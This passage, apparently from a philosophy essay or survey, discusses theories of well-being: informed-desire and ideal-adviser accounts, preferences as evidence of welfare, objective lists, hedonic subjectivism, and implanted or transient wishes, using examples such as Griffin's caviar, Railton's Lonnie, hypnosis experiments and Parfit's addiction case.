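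Neither case is decisive against Heathwood, who could say that the marriage would frustrate years of later preferences and that the pineapple would satisfy a desire that begins with the first bite. The formula has more of an advantage in the two cases that the simplest theory treats alike, the woman who would have loved the cello and the billionaire's pill. Learning what it is like to play the cello might make someone want to play. The pill replaces one set of wants with another without the person learning anything, so a liking that comes only from the pill need not be among the wants of A+.

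But the advantage is smaller if A+ must have experienced every life from the inside, as some versions require. She would then have lived the billionaire's life with the pill already working, and might want it afterward. Some experiences both show people what a thing is like and make them like it, and as far as I can see, the formula doesn't draw a sharp line between these two effects.

### Caviar and the ideal adviser

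Griffin's caviar example shows what is wrong with defining a person's interests by their informed preferences. Caviar would do him no favour until he had trained his palate. In a passage from *Well-Being* (1986) that Heathwood quotes, Griffin agrees that he would want different things if he fully appreciated the nature of everything he could want. But he has not gone through that "daunting improvement", and without it he might get nothing out of those things.

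Griffin's informed self knows how caviar tastes to people who have learned to like it, and wants some. If informed preferences define a person's interests, caviar is therefore good for Griffin. But the actual Griffin hasn't learned to like caviar, and would find it unpleasant if someone served it to him tonight. The view wrongly counts a benefit to his informed self as a benefit to him. Shemmer makes the same point with an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and longs for a hard mathematical problem. Such a problem would be of little use to the actual labourer.

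Describing the options more carefully doesn't save the formula. Griffin's choice could be described as whether to eat caviar *with an untrained palate*, which nobody who knew what that was like would want to do. But his informed self has a trained palate, so he can't want or avoid that experience for himself. He can only have a view about what should happen to somebody with an untrained one.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, changes the question in this way. He imagines giving A full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and flawless reasoning about means, which turns him into A+. A+ then acts as an ideal adviser, saying what he would want his ordinary self to want, or to seek, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

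| | Informed self choosing for himself | Ideal adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | X is good for A if and only if A+ would want X for A+ | X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want X, were A+ in A's place |
| Caviar tonight | A+ loves caviar, so it is good for A | A+ knows that A would dislike it, so it is not good for A |
| Training A's palate | A+ has no use for training, so it is not good for A | A+ wants it for A if the later pleasure is worth the trouble |

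The last row matters as much as the one above it, because the adviser may also want Griffin to develop new tastes. If Griffin is young and rich and enjoys food, his adviser may well want him to start on small amounts of caviar. The adviser of an old man with little money and no interest in food probably would not.

Railton gives his own example of how the first formula goes wrong. A+ already has all the information there is, so he doesn't want any more for himself. The first formula therefore implies that learning something new is never good for anybody. Under the second, learning can be good for A, because A+ would want more knowledge if he were back in A's position.

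The phrase "want A to want" is awkward and can give the wrong answer. Someone who lies awake desperate to sleep might fall asleep sooner if he wanted it less. His adviser would want him to sleep but not to want to sleep. Heathwood's statement of the theory seems better because it asks what the adviser would want the actual person to *get*.

Railton's main illustration is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Unknown to him, he is dehydrated, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this, as well as how unappetising Lonnie would find clear fluids and how quickly they would help. On balance, he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Like Ron's medicine, they are good for Lonnie only as a means. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*,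 suggests that health would be what is good for Lonnie in itself, and argues that Railton has more trouble with such goods.

Lonnie can benefit from the facts behind his adviser's advice without meeting the adviser. If he happens to drink clear fluids and feels better, he may choose them next time, perhaps without knowing why. On Railton's account, as Zhuang describes it, this sort of trial and error can move a person's wants towards his interests. This process would help explain why asking people what they want is usually a good way to find out what would benefit them.

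Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about his body, tastes and surroundings that Lonnie-Plus would take into account, not because Lonnie-Plus wishes it. He compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and puts the chance of a certain rate of decay at one in five. If there is an objective chance of one in five, it explains her judgement, not the reverse.

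Sobel, by contrast, describes the subjectivist as holding that a thing is good for someone *because* she has the right sort of desire for it. This is closer to Railton's position than it looks, since the facts about Lonnie include what he likes and could learn to like. But on Railton's version the adviser only identifies a person's interests, so we can ask why these particular facts about Lonnie constitute an interest. If the answer is that they are the facts that would move his adviser, then the adviser's wish is again being used to explain the interest.

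The change of formula also leaves the adviser's motives unexplained. Heathwood imagines an adviser who feels only disdain for his ignorant former self. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable, though he later called informed-desire accounts the most plausible available.

### How much information is enough

How well informed the informed self must be is a separate question from whether it chooses for itself or gives advice. Fumagalli sorts preference theories by how well informed the person must be, into actual, informed and ideal versions. The informed versions, where he places Griffin, count the preferences people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Harsanyi's true preferences belong with the ideal versions. Fumagalli pairs both the informed and the ideal versions with the adviser formula, so someone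 can hold Griffin's milder standard and still ask what the better-informed person would want for the actual one.

The informed and ideal versions both impose two conditions. One concerns information about the options and the person's circumstances. The other concerns consistency, and the usual example is transitivity: anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Suppose a tenant prefers flat X to flat Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and would pay £10 to move to a flat she prefers. She starts in Z and pays £10 for Y, £10 for X, and then £10 to get back to Z:

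3 × £10 = £30 lost, in the flat where she began

A person can be informed without having consistent preferences, or the reverse. The tenant may know every detail of all three flats and still rank them inconsistently. A man who wrongly believes the river is clean may rank every drink available to him consistently, with river water at the top.

Ideal versions require preferences to be fully informed and fully consistent. Informed versions allow some ignorance and inconsistency, and the amount of information required can vary with the person and the choice. This seems sensible in practice. Someone choosing a sandwich needs to know about her allergies but not where the wheat was grown, while someone choosing an operation needs to know much more.

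Fumagalli defends the informed version because he thinks the objections to preference theories work against the versions based on actual or ideal preferences. Actual preferences often rest on false beliefs. They also shift with irrelevant details, such as how the options are worded, and people may come to prefer what harms them because they have adapted to bad circumstances. Ideal preferences avoid these faults, but critics doubt that a being with complete information and unlimited intelligence would be enough like the actual person for its wishes to bear on her good. Informed preferences fall between the two and belong to someone she could recognisably become.

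He also argues that satisfying preferences tends to make people better off when those preferences are well informed and consistent. The tenant's £30 loss illustrates his point. He cites experiments in which people who realised that their choices were intransitive were willing to change them, which suggests that they regard transitivity as their own standard rather than one economists impose on them.

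This is a good case for relying on informed preferences, but a weaker one for the claim that welfare consists in satisfying them. If people who satisfy informed preferences *tend* to do better, there must be some way of telling how well they do. Fumagalli can say that they do better by their own goals, but then those goals must be informed too.

A threshold for enough information can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the woman buying the used car learns its true mileage and no longer wants it. She wants it again when she learns that the engine is nearly new, but then she learns that the frame has rusted through. If her preference counts as informed after the second discovery, the theory wrongly implies that buying the car is good for her. The theory could require enough information that no further fact would change her mind. That gives the right answer, but it is the same answer full information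 would give. So the milder standard looks like good advice about when to stop investigating, but whether the investigation reached the right result still depends on what she would want with full information.

Supporters of either version hope to explain the three standard cases with a single theory. The hypnotised man would not want to give away his savings if he knew where the wish had come from and how he would feel about it the next day. The four-year-old with appendicitis and the man with psychosis cannot weigh their treatment themselves, so supporters appeal to advisers who can, and who would want the treatment for someone in the patient's position. The car buyer would have wanted a different car if the dealer had told her the truth.

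## The view that preferences are only evidence of a person's interests

Every theory in the last section improves a person's preferences and then identifies her interests with what the improved preferences favour. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that this never works, even for preferences that are informed, rational and "generally spruced up". One problem is that informed preferences need not be self-interested, as with the parent who gives up her career to nurse a sick child. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, points out that even a perfectly rational person might prefer to suffer a harm herself rather than let someone else suffer it, and that satisfying this preference need not make her better off.

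Hausman and McPherson treat a person's preferences as evidence of their welfare, roughly as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature. The reading is useful when the thermometer works, but it is not the temperature itself.

### When a preference is good evidence

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, takes three conditions from Hausman's later work. A person's choices are evidence of what is good for her when:

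1. she has true beliefs about the options open to her;
2. she is a competent judge of what serves her well-being;
3. she is trying to promote her own well-being.

In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, treats this as an easy case of a mistaken choice because the first condition plainly fails. He adds that she might have known about the poison and drunk it to protect Hamlet, in which case the third condition fails instead. Hersch illustrates the second condition with someone so emotionally frail that she wrongly believes she would be better off dead.

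The third condition often fails in everyday life. Fanciullo discusses Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband she would stay sober. Jill prefers wine in one sense and water in another. Fanciullo calls a preference *behavioural* if it takes account of everything that moves her to act, including the promise, and *genuine* if it takes account only of what attracts or repels her. He argues that behavioural preferences are closely tied to choice and genuine ones to welfare. If so, an economist who watches Jill pour herself water learns about her behavioural preference, not the genuine one that is closely tied to her welfare.

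A little probability shows what the conditions are for. Someone's wanting a thing is evidence that it is good for her only if she would have been less likely to want it had it been bad for her:

odds after = odds before × P(she wants it, if it is good for her) ÷ P(she wants it, if it is not)

Suppose a careful buyer who knows the true mileages wants nine in ten of the cars that would suit her and three in ten of those that would not. If the odds that a particular car suits her start out even, her wanting it raises them to 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 to 1. Now suppose the dealer lies about every car on the lot, so that she wants nine in ten of the bad ones as well. The ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and her wanting a car gives us no information about whether it would suit her. (The figures are invented.)

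The other standard cases work the same way. The four-year-old would push the mask away whether or not she needed the operation. The man with psychosis would refuse the treatment whether or not it would help him. The hypnotised man would want to give away his savings whatever this did to him, because his wish depends only on what the hypnotist told him. All three have the preferences they appear to have, but those preferences are poor evidence of what would benefit them, so we don't have to work out what they "really" prefer.

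On this account, even a brief preference can be good evidence of a person's interests. A sudden thirst that lasts only ten minutes can be excellent evidence that someone needs water. A preference can also be bad evidence about one thing and good evidence about another. The child's refusal isn't evidence about the state of her appendix, but it shows that the mask frightens her, which is a reason to find a gentler way of putting her to sleep.

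Informed preferences are still useful on the evidential view, because what the car buyer would have wanted if she had known the mileage is better evidence of her interests than what she did want. Someone who holds this view can therefore ask Harsanyi's question and accept his answer without thinking that the buyer's informed preference makes a different car good for her.

In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) goes further and argues that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare. This seems too strong. Hersch points out that a democratic government may have reason to carry out the will of the people whether or not it benefits them, and that relying on people's preferences may show more respect for their autonomy. A competent patient who is wrong about what is good for her is still deciding about her own body.

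### Whether the view needs a theory of welfare

Two of the three conditions mention well-being. To tell whether someone is a competent judge of her own good, we apparently need to know what her good is. But if we already know that, it is unclear why we should consult her preferences.

Hausman accepts part of this objection. In a passage that Hersch quotes, he says that an economist cannot treat preferences as evidence without "some notion of what is good for people". But he denies that it has to be a philosophical theory. Everyone knows that enjoyment tends to make a life better and illness tends to make it worse, without having to decide what is good in itself or why. Hausman relies on such platitudes to tell when people are judging well. Hersch takes the platitudes to be claims about what is better when other things are equal. For example, it can be a platitude that a weekend of recreation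 is better for people than a weekend of work, even if Casey would earn an extra million dollars by working this weekend.

The history of thermometers makes this reply more plausible. People calibrated them against melting ice and boiling water long before anyone had a good theory of what temperature is. Platitudes could provide similar fixed points for preferences. We would still need preferences for cases that platitudes don't cover. We know that arsenic is bad for people without asking what they want, but no platitude settles whether school uniforms should be made of cotton or polyester. Hersch suggests, on Hausman's behalf, that platitudes show us in what kinds of situation people choose well, and that we can then trust their choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. Although this extrapolation might go wrong, it isn't circular.

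Hersch's own objection is that platitudes support other measures of welfare just as well. People can usually tell how their lives are going, so surveys of life satisfaction pass the test too, though not in every case. In one experiment Hersch cites, finding a dime on a copying machine greatly increased people's reported happiness with their lives as a whole, and we know that a dime doesn't make much difference to anyone's life. But preferences and surveys can disagree even where both pass, and Hausman's account gives no reason to trust one over the other.

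Hersch's clearest example of a disagreement is a 1996 study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman. Patients' preferences had almost no correlation with how long the procedure lasted (0.03). They had a much stronger correlation (0.67) with the average of two figures, the worst pain during the procedure and the mean pain over its last three minutes. Suppose one procedure involves ten minutes of pain at level 8, and another involves the same ten minutes followed by five more at level 2:

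| | Total pain | Average of worst and final pain |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 10 × 8 = 80 | (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8 |
| Longer | 80 + (5 × 2) = 90 | (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5 |

A patient whose preferences follow the second column will prefer the longer procedure, though it includes all the pain of the shorter one and some more. The platitude that more pain is worse doesn't settle which procedure is better for her, because she may have to live with the memory for years, and a milder memory is presumably better for her too. To weigh the memory against the five extra minutes, we would need to know more about welfare than these platitudes.

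Hersch thinks policy-makers who face such conflicts have only unattractive options. They can adopt a theory of welfare, pick a measure for practical reasons such as ease of use, or stop trying to promote well-being through policy. The comparison with thermometers supports him. Two thermometers filled with different liquids can give the same readings at both fixed points and different ones in between, and we can't tell from the fixed points alone which is right.

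The economist Robert Sugden has criticised Hausman on different grounds. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have if she reasoned perfectly, and they say Hausman's 2012 work endorses this approach. They object that the approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

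Hausman now largely agrees with them. His example is Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse on Tuesday night and regrets it on Wednesday morning. Unlike Gertrude, Mary knew what she was eating. She may think her true self refuses dessert, but Hausman notes that she could equally be a food lover still held back by an ascetic upbringing. He doubts that people always have a true preference, because they often form their preferences only when they have to choose. Many employees join a pension plan if their employer enrols them by default, and stay out if it does not. They may be equally content either way, so their contentment is not evidence that they chose well.

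Hausman concludes that Mary's second helping was a mistake because it was likely to harm her, whatever her true preferences are. A cafeteria manager can put the fruit in front of the mousse based on a few generalisations: fruit is healthier, it is good to be healthier, and mousse has no other important advantage. Sugden asked how such rules of thumb could justify a policy aimed at well-being without an account of what well-being is. Hausman admits that they "dodge all the hard questions" about what it consists of, but thinks policy-makers need nothing more to justify moving the fruit. Hausman (2022) continues the argument with Sugden in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*.

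This is a good reply where the stakes are low and people can still take the mousse. Hausman himself calls such generalisations a questionable basis for coercion. They are also enough to show that something has gone wrong in the three standard cases, since nobody needs a theory to know that untreated appendicitis is bad for a child. But they don't show whether it is bad for her because illness is unpleasant, because it will frustrate what she comes to want, or simply because health is good for people. The view that preferences are only evidence of interests therefore still needs an account of what makes something good for a person.

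### A list of goods

According to the objective-list view, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. A typical list might include health, friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure. Most people want these things, which would explain why their preferences are usually a good guide to their interests.

This view easily explains the standard cases. The operation is good for the four-year-old because it protects her health, and we don't have to ask what she would want if she were better informed. The same is true of the man with psychosis, even if he left no record of what he cared about when he was well. The hypnotised man's savings would have paid for many things on the list. The car case is less straightforward because low mileage is not on anyone's list, but a woman whose car keeps breaking down has less time and money for the things that are.

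The view runs into difficulty with people whose preferences show no sign of error. Consider a hermit who found living among other people tedious and has been content on his own for thirty years. If friendship is on the list, he would be better off in that respect with some friends, even if he would feel nothing for them. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Railton thought that a view alienates a person from his own good if it allows that this good might not engage him at all. The resonance requirement is the claim that nothing can be good for a person if he would be entirely indifferent to it.

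A defender of the list can reply that nobody is proposing to force the hermit to socialise. She can also add running one's own life to the list, which would give her a reason to leave him alone. These replies address the worry about interference, but not the complaint that she counts something as good for the hermit that he could never recognise as good for him.

She does better if she chooses the goods carefully. Pallies (2025), in *Hedonic Subjectivism*, notes that on some versions of the view, including Guy Fletcher's, certain objective goods involve a person's attitudes. Friendship is an example, because nobody can be friends with someone to whom he is indifferent. The hermit would then gain no friendship from being surrounded by people he didn't care about. He would first have to come to care about them. The view still implies that his life lacks something valuable, but that is a much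 milder criticism, and many people would agree with it.

### What could support subjectivism

The complaint about the hermit assumes that a person's good must depend on his own attitudes. *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) argues that the idea behind subjectivism does not support the theory, however the idea is stated.

Subjectivism is hard to support without assuming it. The resonance requirement is attractive, but it only limits what can be good for a person. A list theorist can agree that friendship is good only for people who can warm to it, and still hold that it is good for them because of what friendship is. The claim that things are good for a person *because* she favours them just restates subjectivism, so nobody who doubts the theory has any reason to grant it. Another possible claim is that each person is the authority on her own good. If this means that she usually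 knows best, it supports treating her preferences as evidence. If it means that others should let her decide, it concerns how to treat her and leaves open what would make her better off.

The subjectivist's best answer is probably to stop looking for a founding principle and argue from matters of taste. Suppose a woman likes pistachio ice cream and dislikes vanilla, while her brother is the opposite. Neither flavour deserves to be liked more than the other, yet pistachio is better for her and vanilla is better for him. The difference seems to come entirely from their attitudes, which have no justification and need none. Wall and Sobel's *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (2025) defines subjectivism by the role it gives such "warrantless attitudes" in grounding well-being. A subjectivist can then ask why friendship and knowledge should be different.

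This argument shows that some part of welfare depends on attitudes, but it is harder to extend to all of welfare. Someone could hold a hybrid theory, on which ice cream is good for people because they like it, while knowledge is good for them whether or not they like it. Or they could say that pistachio is good for the woman because she enjoys it, and that her wanting it is irrelevant.

### Enjoyment as what preferences indicate

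Pallies develops a theory of this last kind. He holds that the attitudes that make things good or bad for a person are the ones that involve pleasure and displeasure. Something is good for her in virtue of her attitude towards it if and only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for her if and only if she is disposed to take displeasure in it. To take pleasure in something is to have a pleasant experience that represents it. If solar flares caused her to feel pleasure without her having any idea of them, she would not be taking pleasure in them.

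This view differs from hedonism because it holds that the things she takes pleasure in are themselves good for her, in addition to the pleasure. Someone on Nozick's experience machine would feel the pleasure of having written a novel but miss the further good of actually having written one.

Pallies illustrates the theory with violinists who play at a party and never find out whether anyone listened. Newbie expects people to ignore her and would be thrilled to have their attention. Diva takes their attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. Both prefer that the guests listen. Suppose that each has this preference with a strength of 5:

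| | Simplest preference theory | Pallies's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Newbie, if the guests listen | +5 | very good for her |
| Newbie, if they don't | −5 | little or no effect |
| Diva, if the guests listen | +5 | little or no effect |
| Diva, if they don't | −5 | very bad for her |

The simplest theory can't distinguish the two women, but Pallies thinks that only Newbie has much to gain and only Diva has much to lose. If he is right, preferences are incomplete evidence even when a person is competent and well informed. They show which outcome is better for her, but not whether that outcome would benefit her or only spare her a harm.

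A preference that involves no pleasure or displeasure would not be evidence of this part of welfare. Pallies imagines an addict who wears a device that releases a drug into his blood at the press of a button. He has a limitless supply, so he is never anxious about running out. He gets no pleasure from the drug or from the thought of it. He feels an urge at regular intervals, presses the button, and the urge goes away. The simplest theory implies that he benefits every time, at least if he wants the drug for its own sake. Pallies finds this implausible, and most people would agree. Heathwood replies that taking the drug benefits the addict only if he is genuinely attracted to it, meaning that he finds it appealing or feels some enthusiasm for it. Pallies thinks that such states are usually pleasant, and that when they aren't, they don't make anything good for the addict.

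The philosopher David Chalmers describes a harder case, that of "Vulcans", who are conscious but feel no pleasure or displeasure, and still want to advance science, help others and perhaps raise a family. Their lives seem able to go well or badly by their own standards. Pallies has to deny that the Vulcans' attitudes make anything good or bad for them. He argues that planning and acting are not enough to do this, since a being with no inner life could do both, and he challenges Chalmers to say what feeling, other than pleasure or displeasure, would make the difference.

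He supports this with the case of Eva, who walks to work through the park because her parents always told her it was better than walking through the city. She values these walks and believes they are good for her, but takes no pleasure in them. If she gradually stopped valuing them, it seems she would lose nothing. That is plausible for walks in the park, but less so for a Vulcan who solves a scientific problem after working on it for forty years. Pallies could reply that the achievement is good for the Vulcan whatever its attitudes, because his theory covers only the part of welfare that depends on attitudes and allows for objective goods.

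Pleasure also lets Pallies's theory cover infants, who can enjoy milk and warmth before they can rank one thing above another. But he sets aside the problem of ill-informed attitudes. He mentions Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin, and observes that anyone who ties welfare to attitudes has the same options, which are to exclude ill-informed attitudes or to try to explain away the feeling that satisfying them does no good. He favours leaving the theory as it is.

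How the deceived car buyer benefits then depends on exactly what she takes pleasure in. If she enjoys owning a car that has done only 30,000 miles, she gets only the pleasure, because she has no such car. If she enjoys owning this particular car, whatever its mileage, then having it is good for her in itself, at least until it breaks down.

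## Transient preferences: which of a person's changing wishes count

The hypnotised man's wish to give his savings to a stranger lasts only an hour, was planted by somebody else, and conflicts with almost everything else he wants. Any of these features might explain why giving the money away would be bad for him. To find out which does, we can look at wishes that have only some of them.

### Taking the hypnosis case apart

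| Wish | Brief? | Planted by someone else? | Conflicts with other wishes? | Good for the person to satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To give his savings away, for an hour after hypnosis | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| To shoot himself to get back at his mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| To eat ice cream on a hot afternoon | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| To hum a tune on the way home, after hypnosis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, slightly |
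| To watch birds for the rest of his life, after hypnosis | No | Yes | No | Probably |

Only the column about conflict matches the verdicts. A craving for ice cream may pass in ten minutes, but that is no reason to ignore it. If anything, it is a reason to satisfy the craving soon, since ice cream tomorrow won't do so.

Brevity does matter when the effects of satisfying a wish outlast the wish. Suppose the hypnotised man wants to give his money away with a strength of 10 for one hour. Being poor then frustrates other wishes, with a total strength of 2, during each of his next 10,000 waking hours, which is a little under two years:

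(10 × 1) − (2 × 10,000) = −19,990

The ice cream has no such effects, so its sum stays positive.

Now suppose that the hypnotist's suggestion never wears off. The man remains delighted that the stranger has his money, and this outweighs the frustrations of being poor:

(10 × 10,000) − (2 × 10,000) = +80,000

The simplest preference theory now implies that the hypnotist did him a favour. Most people would hesitate to agree, which suggests that the wish's origin is, after all, part of what they object to.

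Parents, teachers and friends cause many of our wishes, so a wish can't be dismissed just because it came from someone else. If the man had given his savings away after hearing a speaker describe a famine, and had never regretted it, few people would say his wish didn't count. The speaker would have given him something to think about, whereas the hypnotist bypassed his judgement. The philosopher Connie Rosati argues that what is good for a person has to suit her, and that a wish produced by hypnosis or brain surgery may be as alien to her as something she could never care about.

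A hypnotist can wrong someone without making him worse off. Suppose a hypnotist gives a man a love of birdwatching without asking him. The man has a serious complaint, but thirty years of happy mornings in the marshes still look good for him. An implanted aversion can also serve a person's other aims, as when a dieter pays a hypnotist to put her off chocolate. I think the origin of a wish matters mainly as a warning that the wish may conflict with the rest of the person's life. An implanted wish is more likely than most to do so, because a hypnotist has no particular reason to choose one that fits.

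### Planting a preference in the laboratory

Psychologists have implanted modest preferences in people. In *The suggestible brain*, Ludwig, Stelzel and colleagues (2013) divided 32 people into two groups. A professional hypnotist suggested to 16 of them that they would feel disgust at certain snacks, sweet for half of them and salty for the others, whenever they saw a particular colour. The other 16 had the same amount of time to suggest the same disgust to themselves. Everyone then bid for snacks such as Mars bars while lying in a brain scanner. The snacks appeared on a blue or a green background, and one of these colours was meant to trigger the disgust.

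Both groups bid less for the targeted snacks on that colour. Vera Ludwig's own account, in CNS Newsletter's *Resisting Temptations and the Power of Suggestion* (2017), adds that the groups did not differ in their bidding, although the hypnotised participants described their disgust as more automatic and physical. Activity also fell in a brain region that tracks how attractive people find things, and the trigger colour affected this region more strongly after hypnosis. So whether the aversion came from somebody else affected how it felt, but not how much people would pay.

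The bids measured how much people wanted a snack at that moment. They don't show whether going without it was good for anyone. A Mars bar is the same on green as on blue, but if the disgust was real and would have lasted while people ate, they would have enjoyed the snack less, and the lower bids would have been correct. The experiment involved only people who responded to hypnosis, and it didn't test how long the aversion lasted.

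Zahedi, Akalin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The nature and persistence of the effects of posthypnotic suggestions*. Fifty people completed the study, whether or not they were easy to hypnotise. After a suggestion meant to make healthy food more desirable, they rated 170 foods from 1 to 7, then had fifteen minutes to fill a basket in a mock online supermarket for an imaginary week of quarantine. They did both tasks twice, once with the suggestion switched on and once with it off. The suggestion increased both their liking for healthy food and the amount they chose. The evidence that it put them off unhealthy food was weak.

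About a week later, the participants repeated the tasks without being hypnotised again, and the effects persisted. An implanted preference can therefore last for days, though this is far short of the forty years a philosopher can stipulate. Nobody paid for the food or ate it. Participants also knew that the suggestion concerned healthy food, so some may have rated that food highly because they thought they were supposed to.

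### Rock and roll at fifty

Tastes also change without hypnosis. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2006) discusses a problem that led Richard Brandt to give up desire theories. Suppose a man has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party his tastes change, and from then on he wants easy listening. If every desire he has ever had counts, decades of wanting rock and roll outweigh a week of wanting something else, and his friends should play music he no longer wants to hear.

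The obvious solution, counting only what a person wants now, fails when his desires are about to change. Heathwood imagines someone who wants pushpin, a children's game, but will lose interest tomorrow and want poetry for the rest of his life. He can have a permanent supply of one or the other. If only his present desire counts, he should take the pushpin, even though it will bore him for decades.

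Heathwood's answer is the concurrence condition, on which a desire counts only if the person has it while he is getting what he wants.

| Which desires count | Music at the party | Pushpin or poetry for life |
|---|---|---|
| All desires, whenever he has them | Rock and roll | Poetry |
| Only present desires | Easy listening, if we ask in the last week; rock and roll, if we ask earlier | Pushpin |
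| Only desires he has when they are satisfied | Easy listening | Poetry |

Another problem with counting only present desires is that whether the party is in the man's interest then depends on when somebody asks, even though neither the party nor his enjoyment of it has changed. The view also implies that a twenty-year-old who doesn't care about being poor at seventy has no interest in avoiding it.

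Concurrence gives the best answers in both cases, but it can seem to give past desires too little weight. Imagine a woman who campaigns for thirty years for a footbridge and loses interest a week before it opens. On Heathwood's condition, the opening doesn't benefit her. Some people will feel that it still completes something in her life. A defender can point out that much of the campaign's benefit to her came earlier, from work and small victories that she wanted at the time. On Heathwood's revised theory, which requires only that she believe she is getting what she wants, it was also good for her to believe all those years that the bridge would be built. In the same way, the man benefited from looking forward to his rock and roll.

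Heathwood also notes that old desires are often decent evidence of what a person wants now or will want later, so friends who had lost touch with the man would be sensible to book a rock band.

### Choosing for a later day

In these examples we know what the person will want later, but people usually have to guess. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked 200 employees of various firms in Amsterdam to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. The options were fruit, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. They knew which of these times the snack would arrive. When the researchers returned, they let everyone choose again.

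| Hunger when choosing, then on delivery | Chose fruit in advance | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack | Of the others, switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, then hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Full, then hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry, then full | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| Full, then full | 74% | 62% | 8% |

The experiment found two effects. First, people's hunger when they chose a snack influenced what they picked for a different day. Among those who would be full when the snack came, 74% of people who were full when choosing picked fruit, compared with 56% of those who were hungry. Today's hunger has no bearing on what someone will enjoy after lunch next week, so this looks like a plain mistake, which Sidgwick's perfect forecast would presumably correct.

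The other effect is that many people switched. About 70 of the 99 who had chosen fruit changed to something unhealthy, while only about 5 of the other 101 changed to fruit. Bad forecasting doesn't easily explain this. The people who were full on both occasions knew from how they felt at the first choice how they would feel at the second, and 62% of those who had picked fruit still switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the craving is because they are having it, but they ask their later selves for a restraint they won't show now.

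Read and van Leeuwen explain the switching with a model in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In their example, one option yields 25 units of benefit at first and 200 later, while a more tempting one yields 100 at first and 100 later. Anything that isn't immediate counts for half:

| | Healthier option | Tempting option |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing on the spot | 25 + (½ × 200) = 125 | 100 + (½ × 100) = 150 |
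| Choosing in advance | ½ × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | ½ × (100 + 100) = 100 |

The person prefers the healthier option in advance and the tempting one on the day. Without the discount, the healthier option totals 225 and the tempting one 200, so the advance choice is better in this example. But the researchers made up those figures, and they never measured how anyone's life went afterwards. Their results show that preferences shift in a predictable direction, not that the earlier preference was closer to people's interests. One chocolate bar does very little harm, and someone who enjoys it may be better off than if he had eaten the apple. The case for the apple is stronger if he chooses the chocolate every afternoon.

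### Whether information removes a temporary wish

The informed-preference view can discount the hypnotised man's wish only if information would remove it, which is doubtful. Suppose somebody tells him everything. He might answer that he understands perfectly well, and that he still wants the stranger to have the money. Ludwig's second group gives some support to this possibility. They knew exactly where their disgust came from, because they had planted it themselves, and they still bid less for the snacks. (They were trying to keep it, of course, which the hypnotised man might not be.)

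Information works better when a temporary preference depends on a belief. *Mapping expectancy-based appetitive placebo effects onto the brain in women* describes an experiment that led some participants to expect that a drink of water would make them hungrier, and others that it would make them less hungry. Those in the first group valued food more highly. The difference would probably have shrunk if the participants had known the truth about the water. The hypnotised man's wish need not depend on such a belief.

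Brandt's test gives the right answer about this man, but for a bad reason. The test is whether a desire would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the facts. A wish that lasts an hour fails because it will be over before the reflection has got very far. The craving for ice cream fails for the same reason, yet nobody thinks satisfying it is a mistake.

An ideal adviser doesn't obviously help either. If we inform the man as he is during that hour, his adviser may share the implanted wish and recommend giving the money away. If we instead inform the man as he was the day before, that adviser would certainly object. But then our choice of the earlier man over the later one settles the matter, and the information adds little. Heathwood complains that philosophers bring in idealised desires to solve every difficulty, and points out that a fully informed person can coherently change what he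 wants for its own sake. If he does, we still have to decide which of his informed desires count.

### Giving people wishes in order to satisfy them

The simplest theory implies, as the billionaire's pill showed, that we could benefit people by giving them new wishes that are easy to satisfy. In Parfit's example, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour, which you never will, because he will give you a lifetime's supply. The injections bring no pleasure and have no other effects.

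Suppose the desire has a strength of 10 and you live for another forty years:

10 × 365 × 40 = 146,000

The simplest theory counts this as an enormous benefit, but almost nobody would accept the offer. The concurrence condition doesn't solve this problem, because you want each injection when you get it.

Parfit suggested counting only global preferences, those about the shape of one's life or a large part of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, even if the addiction would give them many more satisfied desires. This approach avoids counting the addiction as a benefit, but it lets a person's view of her life as a whole overrule what she wants within it, and such views can be mistaken, as the frightened dental patient's was.

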